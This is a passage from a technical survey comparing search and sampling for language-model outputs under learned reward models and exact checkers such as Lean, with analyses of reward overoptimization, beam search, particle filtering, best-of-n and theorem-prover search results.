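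## Search and sampling with learned reward models

A learned reward model overrates some outputs and underrates others, so the highest-scoring output is often one it has overrated. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that best-of-n can return worse outputs as n grows. Guided search selects by score at every step, so a scoring error can remove a good partial output long before it is complete.

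### How errors reach the top of the ranking

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan analyse this problem for searches that use a process reward model. They call a prefix viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. In their model, a prefix's score is its true value plus a bias plus noise, and the noise is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A greedy search, which keeps only one prefix, loses the correct answer when a non-viable prefix outscores every viable one. Their theorem gives a minimum for the probability of this. For any number a,

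P(failure) ≥ Φ(a)^N₊ × [1 − Φ(a + Γ/σ)^N₋]

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of viable and non-viable candidate prefixes, and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a. Γ is the largest lead of any viable prefix over any non-viable one before noise is added. The proof sets a cutoff score, and the first factor covers the case where every viable prefix stays below it. The second factor covers the case where noise lifts at least one non-viable prefix above it.

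The table gives the exact probabilities when every viable prefix has a true score 2σ higher than every non-viable one. These probabilities are higher than the theorem's minimum.

| Viable candidates | Non-viable candidates | Prefixes kept | Chance of losing every viable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 68% |
| 1 | 99 | 8 | 28% |
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 7% |

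A wider beam is less likely to lose the answer, because a beam of width w loses it only if at least w non-viable prefixes outscore every viable one. Keeping eight prefixes instead of one reduces this risk from 68% to 28%.

Drawing ten times as many candidates from the same model normally produces ten times as many viable ones, and the risk then falls from 33% to 7% (last row of the table). Independent noise therefore doesn't explain why a larger search can do worse than a smaller one.

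Systematic errors in the reward model can explain why a wider search sometimes does worse. Suppose 1% of candidates are dead ends that the reward model scores above every viable prefix. A search that keeps one prefix out of eight has an 8% chance of encountering such a candidate at the first selection, while one that keeps 32 out of 256 has a 92% chance. The wider beam still keeps mostly viable prefixes at first, since only two or three of the 32 are likely to be overrated. But if the extensions of an overrated prefix are overrated too, they make up most of the beam after the second selection and all of it after the third.

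A search that never backtracks also becomes more likely to fail as the solution gets longer. If each step has a 5% chance of discarding every viable prefix, the search has a 79% chance of losing them all within 30 steps. Joo and Klabjan assume that scores become more accurate later in a solution, so the risk grows because there are more selections, not because the scores get worse.

A prefix is viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. This definition is very lenient, because a language model can notice a mistake and correct it, so almost any prefix is viable. In experiments, the test is stricter, and a prefix counts as a dead end if a small number of sampled continuations all fail.

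### Verifier-guided search at larger budgets

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling from the same model. They used two kinds of verifier. An outcome value model estimates the value function by predicting the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

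Search initially outperformed repeated sampling but then fell behind. The table shows its lead, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the five difficulty levels of the MATH benchmark.

| Verifier | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
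| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

With one solution, search helped most on problems of moderate difficulty, as Snell and colleagues had found in 2024. With 32 solutions, search did worst on the harder problems, where guidance should be most useful. Its deficit grew when the test problems were harder than the training problems. On Level 5 problems, the deficit with the outcome value model rose from 23.9 to 32.8 points when the training set contained only Levels 1 to 4.

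The comparison favors search in one respect, because Yu and colleagues matched the two methods on the number of finished solutions, but search sampled eight candidate steps for every solution it kept. Search therefore generated roughly eight times as much text, which partly explains its lead with one solution. Coverage, however, favors varied solutions, and solutions from one beam often share an opening. A method with lower coverage can still be better at producing a single good answer, which Yu and colleagues did not study.

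To find out where search went wrong, Yu and colleagues examined runs in which the search used the outcome value model to keep 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They called a path valid if at least one of its sampled continuations reached the right answer, using 4 continuations for GSM8K, the easier benchmark, and 16 for MATH. Between 77% and 89% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, occurred because the search discarded every valid path at some step. In the rest, the language model had generated no valid path to choose from. The validity labels are rough, since a path whose continuations each have a 5% chance of success would be labeled invalid 44% of the time on MATH.

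They also looked at the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid path, but the verifier's success at keeping one levelled off or fell. This fits the example with systematic errors better than the one with independent noise.

Sampling prefixes at random, with a preference for high scores, kept a valid path more often than taking the eight with the highest scores. Yu and colleagues gave each prefix a probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is a temperature. The table shows the gain in percentage points for DeepSeekMath 7B. For the last two rows, the training data excluded the level being tested.

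| Test problems | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH | 2.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Unseen Level 4 | 8.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Unseen Level 5 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 11.2 |

If scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 makes the best candidate at most 1.11 times as likely as the worst, so selection is almost uniform. So on the harder problems, nearly random pruning kept a valid path more often than pruning by the verifier's ranking. But the test measured only whether at least one valid path survived a selection. A random choice may keep one valid path along with seven bad ones, and Yu and colleagues did not report how many problems a complete search with random pruning would solve.

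### Keeping prefixes that do not share errors

Joo and Klabjan propose a deterministic remedy. Instead of keeping the m prefixes with the highest scores, their search keeps the set of m that maximises

(sum of scores) − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs in the set)

The sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each prefix's similarity to itself, which is 1. Its square root is close to m for m near-identical prefixes and √m for m unrelated ones, so redundant sets receive a larger penalty.

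The formula comes from a worst-case argument. If similar prefixes have similar scoring errors, and a constant B limits how large and uneven the errors can be, then the penalty is exactly the largest total error the set could have. The search therefore maximises a guaranteed lower bound on the set's total true value.

Suppose the search keeps two of three prefixes. The first two score 0.90 and 0.88 and have a similarity of 0.95. The third scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. With B = 0.3, the first two have a combined value of 1.78 − 0.59 = 1.19, while the first and third have a combined value of 1.70 − 0.44 = 1.26. The search therefore keeps the first and third, which guards against the first two both being overrated for the same reason.

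The theorem concerns independent noise, while the penalty is meant to protect against errors that similar prefixes share. These shared errors are probably more important, for the reasons given above, but the theorem doesn't show that the penalty works against them.

Joo and Klabjan measured the accuracy of the method, called maximin search, on MATH500. They used two small language models along with a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model, and set budgets of 16 and 64 solutions.

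| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | Phi-3.5-mini, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search on likelihood | 72.2% | 75.2% | 53.6% | 53.0% |
| Best-of-n | 75.2% | 76.8% | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| Beam search on reward | 72.4% | 76.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Maximin search | 76.8% | 78.8% | 63.8% | 70.2% |

Ordinary reward-guided beam search was no better than best-of-n in three of the four columns. Maximin search was better than both in all four, and it beat best-of-n by 0.4 to 4.4 points.

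Across four benchmarks, Joo and Klabjan report an average improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary reward-guided beam search, and the best result in 14 of 16 settings, including four ties. The accuracies in their results table imply smaller relative gains of about 3% to 28%, depending on the model and budget, or 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The largest percentage gains come from AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% nearly doubles the accuracy but amounts to about two more problems solved. For Phi on AIME 2024, the text reports a rise from 6.7% to 13.3%, but the table lists 7.8% and 8.9%.

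A test on 100 problems, with artificial noise added to the scores, gives some further support. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered the accuracy of ordinary search by 12.7% and that of maximin search by 1.4%, relative to each method's accuracy without noise. A standard deviation of 3 lowered maximin's accuracy by only 5.4%. Noise that large would overwhelm any score between 0 and 1, so most of maximin's accuracy on these problems may not have depended on the reward model.

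### Whether typical outputs resist reward errors

Puri and colleagues recommend sampling for a more general reason. They argue that search looks for the mode of a distribution that includes the reward model's errors, while sampling explores its typical set. The typical set consists of outputs that each have ordinary probability but together account for nearly all of the total, like the biased coin's runs with about ten tails. Puri and colleagues expect this set to change less than the mode when the reward model is wrong.

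One of Puri and colleagues' arguments doesn't apply to text. They point out that the mode depends on how one describes the outcomes, whereas sampling does not. This is true of continuous quantities, because changing the scale changes the density. If a length has a log-normal distribution, for example, the most probable length differs from the length with the most probable logarithm. But texts are discrete, so relabelling them doesn't change their probabilities, and the most probable text remains the most probable.

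The claim about errors holds only in some cases. It holds when the only error concerns a single output, like the earlier program that stores the expected test answers. A perfect search for the mode always returns that program, while a sampler returns it about once in 300 draws.

Now suppose the checker's errors are widespread. The base model succeeds 1% of the time, and the checker passes every correct output and 5% of the incorrect ones. Of every 10,000 outputs, 100 correct and 495 incorrect ones pass, so an exact posterior sampler is right only about 17% of the time. If one correct solution has a base probability of 0.4% and the accepted failures are spread over thousands of different texts, the mode-finder is right every time.

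More computation cannot improve the sampler's 17%, because the error is in the target distribution. The percentage falls as tasks get harder, and at a success rate of 0.1%, only 2% of the outputs the same checker accepts are correct. A second checker with the same error rate would raise the original 17% to 80% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but two reward models trained on similar data are likely to share many mistakes.

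Sampling limits how much a single scoring error can raise an output's probability. With a binary checker, conditioning on a pass multiplies an output's probability by at most one over the pass rate, or about 17 in this example. An incorrect output that the base model writes once in a million tries therefore remains very rare, even if the checker always accepts it. With graded rewards, the limit depends on β. If the reward model overrates that one-in-a-million output by 5β relative to all the others, it appears about once in 7,000 draws from the tilted distribution. At 10β it appears in 2% of draws, and at 14β in more than half. With a small enough β, an exact sampler exploits the reward model as thoroughly as a search does.

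### Particle filtering against guided search

Puri and colleagues compared their particle filter with best-of-n, weighted best-of-n and a form of beam search called DVTS. Weighted best-of-n adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. DVTS runs several beam searches on separate subtrees so that they don't all converge on similar solutions. Each method had a budget of 64 solutions and used the same reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table gives their accuracies on MATH500.

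| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy solution | 26.8% | 49.9% | 70.0% | 79.6% |
| Best-of-n | 46.6% | 58.6% | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| Weighted best-of-n | 47.8% | 59.0% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| DVTS | 52.8% | 65.7% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Particle filter | 59.6% | 74.4% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

The filter led with all four models, by 7 to 9 points over DVTS on the general-purpose Llama models and by about 2 points on the specialised mathematics Qwen models. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it led by one problem with three of the models and by two with the fourth.

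Puri and colleagues summarise the filter's advantage over DVTS as a scaling rate 4 to 16 times better, based on the budget each method needs to reach the same accuracy. With the smaller Llama model, the filter needed 8 solutions to match DVTS with 32. With the larger one, it needed 8 to match DVTS with 128. They did not test ordinary beam search. Earlier work had found it less accurate than DVTS at budgets above 16, and the available implementation was slower.

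The paper doesn't state how the particle filter picks its final answer. The printed algorithm returns the whole set of particles, and the final answer could come from a vote, the highest score or a random draw. Without knowing which, readers can't separate the benefit of random resampling from the benefit of the method for choosing the final answer.

How the reward model scores partial solutions also matters. Puri and colleagues tried the last step's score, the lowest step score, the product of the step scores, and a single score for the whole partial solution. The single score worked best for the particle filter as the budget grew.

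These results support random selection, but they don't show that sampling from the posterior beats search, because the filter counts the scores repeatedly and so targets a different distribution. The filter's resampling rule is essentially Yu and colleagues' random selection at a temperature of 1, which raised the chance of keeping a valid path by 5.4 points on MATH. Giannone and colleagues describe a loss of variety among particles, which shows that random selection can still concentrate too quickly on a few candidates.

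The results also suggest that search works better with a better process reward model. DVTS matched or beat weighted best-of-n for every model on both benchmarks in Puri and colleagues' experiments, whereas search with a process reward model fell far behind repeated sampling in Yu and colleagues'. Yu and colleagues trained their reward model on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of step labels that they describe as noisy. Puri and colleagues ran their filter on 100 problems with several reward models, and it did worse with one trained on Math-Shepherd labels than with the Qwen reward model. This is only indirect evidence about search, since one team measured coverage, the other measured the accuracy of a single answer, and the language models also differed.

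### Chains of revisions and the final vote

Faria and Smith compared QAlign, which repeatedly regenerates the end of a response, with methods that draw independent responses. They used an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and a general-purpose reward model. Each method had 1,024 samples per question.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6% | 74.3% | 45.3% | 57.1% | 59.3% |
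| Voting | 49.4% | 86.3% | 43.7% | 59.4% | 72.6% |
| Weighted voting | 53.0% | 85.2% | 46.1% | 62.2% | 49.5% |
| QAlign | 58.0% | 87.8% | 51.5% | 62.5% | 75.4% |

QAlign beat best-of-n by 26.4 points on MATH500, but most of that gap comes from voting. Best-of-n returns the response with the highest reward, while QAlign returns the most common answer in its chain. Plain voting, which ignores the reward model, beat best-of-n by 17.8 points.

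Weighted voting is a fairer comparison. It draws responses from the base model and gives each response's answer a vote proportional to exp(reward/β). With unlimited samples, it would return the same answer as QAlign, because both take a vote under the tilted distribution. QAlign beats weighted voting by 5.0 points (25 problems) on MATH500 and by 0.3 to 5.4 points on the other multiple-choice and mathematics tests.

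The largest gap is on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows detailed instructions. Its responses have no short answer to count, so the voting methods return the response that shares the most wording with the others. Weighting by reward lowered the result from 72.6% to 49.5%, possibly because a few responses with very high rewards dominated the comparison. QAlign can generate more responses similar to the ones it has accepted, so it depends less on putting extreme weights on a few independent draws.

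QAlign also scored slightly higher on average than voting with a preference-trained version of the model (67.1% versus 65.6%). For the same number of samples, it generated roughly half as much text as the other methods.

In another experiment, Faria and Smith trained a reward model specifically for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and generated up to 4,096 solutions per problem. Best-of-n beat QAlign at smaller budgets, but at larger budgets its error rate started to rise while QAlign's continued to fall. With the general-purpose reward model, best-of-n started to get worse at a smaller budget.

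When the test was repeated on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in math word problems and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, and both best-of-n and weighted voting performed worse. QAlign eventually matched plain voting, which ignores the reward model. QAlign was therefore somewhat resistant to bad scores, but using the reward model gave it no advantage.

*The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) applies a similar sampler to models without instruction training. Its method, Energy-Based Decoding, revises a response much as QAlign does, but starts from the best of four responses and cuts the response only at the boundaries between blocks of text. It raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.8 to 44.5, and Qwen2.5-7B's average score on tests with objective answers from 0.398 to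 0.557.

Ordinary sampling is a weak baseline here. A model without instruction training often continues a prompt as if it were part of a document instead of answering it, so any method that favours responses that look like answers should help a lot. The gain shows that such models can produce much better responses than they do by default, but it doesn't show that posterior sampling is better than searching for the highest reward.

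The target distribution is also less stable than the formula implies. Wang and colleagues rescale each prompt's rewards by the mean and standard deviation of the four initial responses. If rewards are normally distributed, 95% of standard deviations estimated from four draws fall within a more than sixfold range, so the effective β can vary several-fold between runs on the same prompt. The acceptance rule also assumes that the same cut is available before and after a revision. This may not be true when the revision changes the response's length, because the blocks depend on that length.

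### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty limits how far a model moves from its starting distribution, but it cannot limit the damage from every kind of reward error. It can fail when reward errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but more common than under an exponential distribution. Kwa and colleagues (2024) call this failure *Catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

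Suppose the reward model overrates a base-model output by more than t with probability 1/t². Consider a policy that samples from the base model 99.9% of the time and otherwise samples only from the base model's outputs that are overrated by more than a million. These outputs have a total base probability of 10⁻¹², so sampling only from them would give a KL divergence from the base model of log(10¹²), or 27.6 nats. Sampling from them 0.1% of the time gives at most a thousandth of that, about 0.028 nats, but raises the average reward by at least about 1,000.

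With a threshold of 10¹⁰ and a frequency of 0.01%, the KL divergence falls to at most 0.005 nats and the gain in average reward rises to about a million. By raising the threshold and lowering the frequency further, a policy can achieve any average reward with a divergence as close to zero as one likes. Its true quality stays almost the same as the base model's, provided that the rare outputs aren't extraordinarily good or bad. No positive β prevents this. The KL-regularised objective has no maximum, and the normalising constant of the tilted distribution is infinite, so there is no correct distribution to sample from.

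Light-tailed errors are much less harmful. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances τ² and σ², tilting raises the average reward by (τ² + σ²)/β and the average true quality by τ²/β. If the two variances are equal, half of the increase in reward reflects an increase in true quality, however small β becomes.

Bounded scores, such as those between 0 and 1, cannot have a heavy tail in this sense, although overrating an output can still multiply its weight by up to exp(1/β). For all three unbounded reward models they used, Faria and Smith found that the rewards of many responses to one prompt looked like a mixture of two bell curves. This is mildly reassuring, but the largest errors may occur in outputs too rare to appear among a thousand responses.

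### Choosing n and repairing best-of-n

Best-of-n avoids the rarest errors when n is small, because the base model is unlikely to produce them. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that, with a well-chosen n, best-of-n is as good as any method that only draws responses from the base model and scores them. A 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues, which found best-of-n suboptimal, had left the opposite impression.

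Huang and colleagues measure average true reward and assume that the reward model's squared error is small. Sriraman and Block instead measure the win rate, the probability that the chosen response is better than a fresh draw from the base model, and assume that the reward model usually ranks pairs of responses correctly. Their assumption is closer to how people train reward models and, like best-of-n, depends only on the order of the scores.

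When the reward model is imperfect, increasing n can lower the win rate. Suppose the reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it puts the worst 1% above all the others. It then misorders about 2% of pairs. Best-of-10 has a win rate of 82%, because its sample usually contains none of the overrated responses and it returns the best of the ten. The samples for best-of-100 include at least one overrated response 63% of the time, and the win rate is 37%. Best-of-1,000 almost always returns one of the worst responses, and its win rate is below 1%.

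Sriraman and Block therefore add a penalty for giving responses much more probability than the base model does, and prove that performance no longer declines as the number of samples grows. In the example, choosing at random from the top-scoring tenth of the responses imposes such a limit, because it multiplies no response's probability by more than about ten. One in ten of the chosen responses is bad, the others are very good, and the win rate is about 86% for any large number of samples. This rule is a form of posterior sampling in which success means scoring in the top tenth.

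Huang and colleagues proposed a different penalty, based on chi-squared divergence. Sriraman and Block prove that this penalty can be arbitrarily worse than their own when the goal is a high win rate. They also note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the chi-squared method or needed fewer samples.

The best degree of caution may differ from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compares weighting responses by exp(reward/β), as the tilted distribution does, with weighting them in proportion to their reward. At β = 0.1, a response with a reward of 1 gets 148 times the weight of one with a reward of 0.5 under the exponential rule, and twice the weight under the proportional rule. The paper's analysis favours the exponential rule when high scores are rare and the proportional rule when many responses score near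 the maximum. It calls the second case heavy-tailed, but this is unrelated to the unbounded errors of Catastrophic Goodhart.

Hsu and colleagues' method estimates from the sampled scores how crowded the top of the score range is, then uses a rule between the two. They report improvements over fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. The theoretical case is weaker because it compares upper limits on how badly each rule can do, and the rule with the lower limit isn't necessarily better.

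In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) use a small set of prompts with known correct answers to decide how far to rely on each reward model. They start from soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). As n grows, its divergence from a fixed target, the tilted distribution, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while ordinary best-of-n keeps moving further from the base model. They then combine the scores of several language models and reward models, choosing the weights that give the best results on the prompts. A reward model that doesn't help can receive a weight near zero, and one that scores bad responses higher can receive a negative weight. They report that this makes the method more robust to reward errors without reducing its performance on visual questions and mathematics.

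Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues derive this for yes-or-no questions, assuming that each model's evidence for the correct answer follows a bell curve. If each model is right 69% of the time, combining four models with independent errors raises this to 84%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models reach only 74%, and an unlimited number would reach 76%.

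## Search and sampling with exact checkers

The case for search is strongest when any correct output will do and a program can recognise one. Someone who wants a theorem proved needs only one valid proof, regardless of whether it is typical of the base model's successes or how often another run would return it. A method that always finds the same proof is as useful as an exact posterior sampler, and more useful if it finds the proof sooner. The relevant measure is therefore coverage within a given budget.

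### Errors that remain

People usually write Lean proofs as a series of tactics, commands that each transform the current goals, and Lean's kernel checks the finished proof. A learned score that overrates an invalid proof can waste computation, but it can't make the kernel accept the proof. After the tree-search prover in *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) marks a theorem as solved in its tree, it replays the chosen tactics from the start and submits the result to Lean, because a tactic can leave part of the proof unfinished.

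Lean's kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. Lean can also time out. *h1* (2026) tests a prover on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and every attempt at problem 125 ran into Lean timeouts.

An exact final check doesn't prevent pruning errors. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) breaks a theorem into lemmas and abandons any that a language model judges unprovable. If the model is wrong about a lemma needed in every proof the search could otherwise find, the search fails however long it runs. With an exact checker, the only harm from such an error is a missed proof, whereas with a learned verifier it can also lead to a wrong answer.

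### Ten steps that each succeed half the time

Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and the model has a one-in-two chance of writing each step well. A complete attempt then succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average. The table compares the average number of steps the model has to write to get a proof.

| Method | Steps written |
|---|---|
| Whole proofs, checked at the end | 10,240 |
| Whole proofs, each abandoned at its first bad step | 2,046 |
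| Step by step, with exact scores | 20 |
| Step by step, with scores that pass 10% of bad steps | 47 |

With exact scores, each step takes two tries. In the last row, a run that accepts a bad step continues to the end, fails and starts again. About 39% of runs accept no bad steps, so even a fairly unreliable score saves more than 99% of the work if its errors are independent.

Systematic mistakes are worse. If the score always rejects the correct step at one of the ten positions, a search that discards rejected steps never succeeds, while independent sampling still succeeds after 1,024 attempts on average.

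The saving also depends on how the difficulty is spread across the steps. Suppose nine steps are certain to succeed and the tenth succeeds once in 1,024 tries. Independent sampling needs as many steps as before, but step-by-step search now needs 1,033. The saving falls from a factor of 500 to a factor of ten because the tenth step alone still takes about 1,024 tries.

Lean rejects an invalid tactic immediately, so it gives exact feedback on some bad steps. But a valid tactic can still lead to a dead end, and detecting that early requires a good value estimate.

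### One prover with and without tree search

The cleanest comparison is in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which tested the same 7-billion-parameter model with sampling and with search on miniF2F, a benchmark with 244 test problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In the sampling version, the model writes complete proofs independently. In the search version, it also writes complete proofs, but when one fails, Lean finds the first error and the steps before it become branches of a tree. The search then picks a point in the tree, and the model tries to finish the proof from there.

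Every unfinished proof has a reward of 0, so that reward can't guide this search. The search instead uses a separate reward, which is 1 whenever a new proof adds a new state to the tree. It gives recent rewards more weight because new states become harder to find as the tree grows. The search therefore spreads out instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring branch.

| Proofs generated per problem | Independent sampling | Tree search |
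|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% |

At the largest budget, search solved six more problems than sampling. With 25,600 proofs it nearly matched what sampling achieved with 102,400, so it reduces the number of proofs needed by at most about a factor of four. On the 186 test problems of ProofNet, which come from undergraduate textbooks, search solved slightly fewer than sampling at 3,200 proofs (21.5% against 22.0%) and more at 25,600 (25.3% against 23.7%). These budgets count generations, not tokens, and search probably generated less text because a continuation is shorter than a whole proof.

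Most of the gain depended on the novelty reward. Without it, the score at the largest budget fell to 61.1%, only two more problems than independent sampling solved. Removing Lean's description of the current goals from the model's input lowered the score by the same amount.

### Provers that kept step-by-step search

Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, use best-first search, which keeps every unexplored proof state in a queue and always expands the one with the highest score. Unlike a beam, the queue never deletes a state, so a low score delays a branch without removing it. The score of a state reached by L tactics is

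score = (log p(a₁) + … + log p(a_L)) / L^α,

where p is the model's probability for each tactic. At α = 0, a path of four tactics with probability 0.5 each scores −2.77 and ranks below a single tactic with probability 0.1, which scores −2.30. At α = 0.5, the longer path scores −1.39 and comes first. The prover has no value function. Its variety comes from drawing two tactics at random for each state, at a temperature of 1.1, and from repeating the whole search up to 2,048 times.

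*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which uses a tree search like AlphaZero's, with a learned value for each state. AlphaProof keeps sampling new tactics at states the search visits often. Reaper-1, the 1.7-billion-parameter model in *REAP*, follows the same design. Its search also merges tactics from one state that lead to identical new states. This reduces the splitting of visit counts among equivalent branches, a problem that affects tree search over ordinary text.

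The table shows what each prover gained from more search. Formal-imo is a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems without the geometry.

| Prover | Benchmark | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover | miniF2F | 64 searches | 2,048 searches | 65.0% → 70.8% |
| AlphaProof | formal-imo | 2 minutes on one chip | 12 hours on one chip | 33.2% → 43.7% |
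| Reaper-1 | miniF2F | 512 simulations per search | 8,192 simulations per search | 77.0% → 79.9% |

AlphaProof's extra 10.5 points took 360 times the computation. Hubert and colleagues raised the formal-imo score further, to 58.3%, by training the model on variants of each problem it was trying to solve, using 500 chip-days per problem. None of these reports includes results for independently sampled whole proofs from the same model, so they show that more search helps, but not that it helps more than sampling would.

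The learned value also seems to matter less than the cost example suggests. BFS-Prover, which has no learned value, beat two earlier provers that used one, although with a different model and budget. A more direct test set every value in Reaper-1's search to zero, and the number of problems solved fell only from 195 to 193. On the 193 problems that both versions solved, the values shortened the average proof from 17.4 tactics to 16.5. For this model and benchmark, the values affected proof length more than the number of problems solved.

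Comparisons between provers at pass@32, which allows 32 attempts per problem, are hard to interpret because the compute budget per attempt can differ greatly. Two whole-proof models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Pythagoras-Prover-4B, solved 84.6% and 86.1% of miniF2F at pass@32. Reaper-1 solved 79.9% at pass@32, but each of its attempts is a search with up to 8,192 simulations.

Cost comparisons can also mislead when they leave out failed searches. *h1* compares its spending with that of another system, AlphaProof Nexus, only on successful searches, because Nexus doesn't report the cost of its failures. If each search costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, counting only the successful searches gives a cost of $10 per proof, but getting a proof actually costs $100 on average.

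### Whole proofs with feedback

By early 2026, according to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), methods that write whole proofs led PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, but search was still in use. *Aristotle* (2025) combined guided proof search with informal reasoning and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. BFS-Prover's successor, from Xin, Zheng and colleagues' *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (2025), uses a general-purpose model to divide the theorem into subgoals and runs a tree search on each. It solved 41.4% of ProofNet and 95.1% of miniF2F, and its miniF2F score was about level with those of the best whole-proof models of the time.

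Many newer systems lie between the two approaches: they write whole proofs but revise the ones that fail. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes this as a tree search in which the root is the theorem and every other node is a failed proof. The prover writes a proof from scratch when it picks the root, and revises a failed proof when it picks that proof's node. If it picks nodes uniformly at random, only about five of its first 99 proofs are written from scratch. That would be a poor strategy if the first few attempts all shared a bad idea.

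*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws five whole proofs for each miniF2F problem and then runs a tree search on those still unsolved. The table also includes an alternative second phase, in which the model writes up to thirty more whole proofs in six rounds and reflects on its earlier errors before each round. The costs cover only the second phase.

| Method | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Cost | GPT-6 Luna | Cost |
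|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent proofs | 71.7% | – | 61.1% | – |
| Then more whole proofs, with reflection | 84.0% | $2.48 | 76.2% | $2.85 |
| Then tree search | 86.9% | $0.77 | 82.8% | $1.36 |

Tree search solved more problems at a third to a half of the cost. This is good evidence that it uses feedback efficiently, but Acharya and colleagues didn't test independent sampling at the same total cost. The tree also explains only part of the gain. Of the 37 additional problems that the search solved with Claude Haiku 5.5, ten needed no further call to the language model, because standard automated tactics repaired a failed proof from the first phase. Only 16 of the 37 proofs continued from a verified partial proof.

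On harder problems, search with feedback can far outperform independent attempts. In *ProofEvolve* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of PutnamBench with 16 independent attempts per problem, while an evolutionary search with the same model solved 71.2%. The budgets weren't equal, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about efficiency. But unlike independent attempts, the search used feedback on partial progress. It scored each proof plan by how much of it Lean had certified, so the score rose with each lemma proved, while a pass/fail reward stays at 0 until the proof is complete. In one successful run, Lean certified lemmas at iterations 5, 7, 10 and 11.

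This may explain why the earlier value function added so little and feedback adds so much here. Later attempts can reuse a certified lemma, while a learned value is only a prediction. But certified lemmas don't guarantee success, and the failed runs stalled with part of the plan unproved.

### Searching over programs

A half-written program usually can't run, so program search can't get feedback partway through, as proof search does from Lean after each tactic. Program search therefore tends to revise whole programs. An evolutionary algorithm has the model write variants of an existing program, tests them, and uses the best ones as the starting point for the next round.

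The tests are also a weaker check than a proof. A program that is wrong on 2% of inputs passes 20 randomly chosen tests 67% of the time, and 200 tests about 1.8% of the time. If a method tries 100 programs that each have a different bug of this size, there is an 83% chance that at least one passes all 200 tests. Search and independent sampling both face this problem whenever they continue until something passes. The problem is worst on hard tasks, where a wrong program may pass all the tests long before the method finds a correct one.

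Evolutionary algorithms can also get stuck revising one family of programs. Gideoni and Gal (2026), in *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling*, propose choosing the next parent at random instead of always taking the best. From the current program x, the model writes N variants, and each variant x′ becomes the parent with probability proportional to

R(x′)^β / p(x′ | x),

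where R is the reward, p is the model's probability of writing that variant, and a larger β favours high rewards more strongly. At the end, the algorithm returns the best program it has seen.

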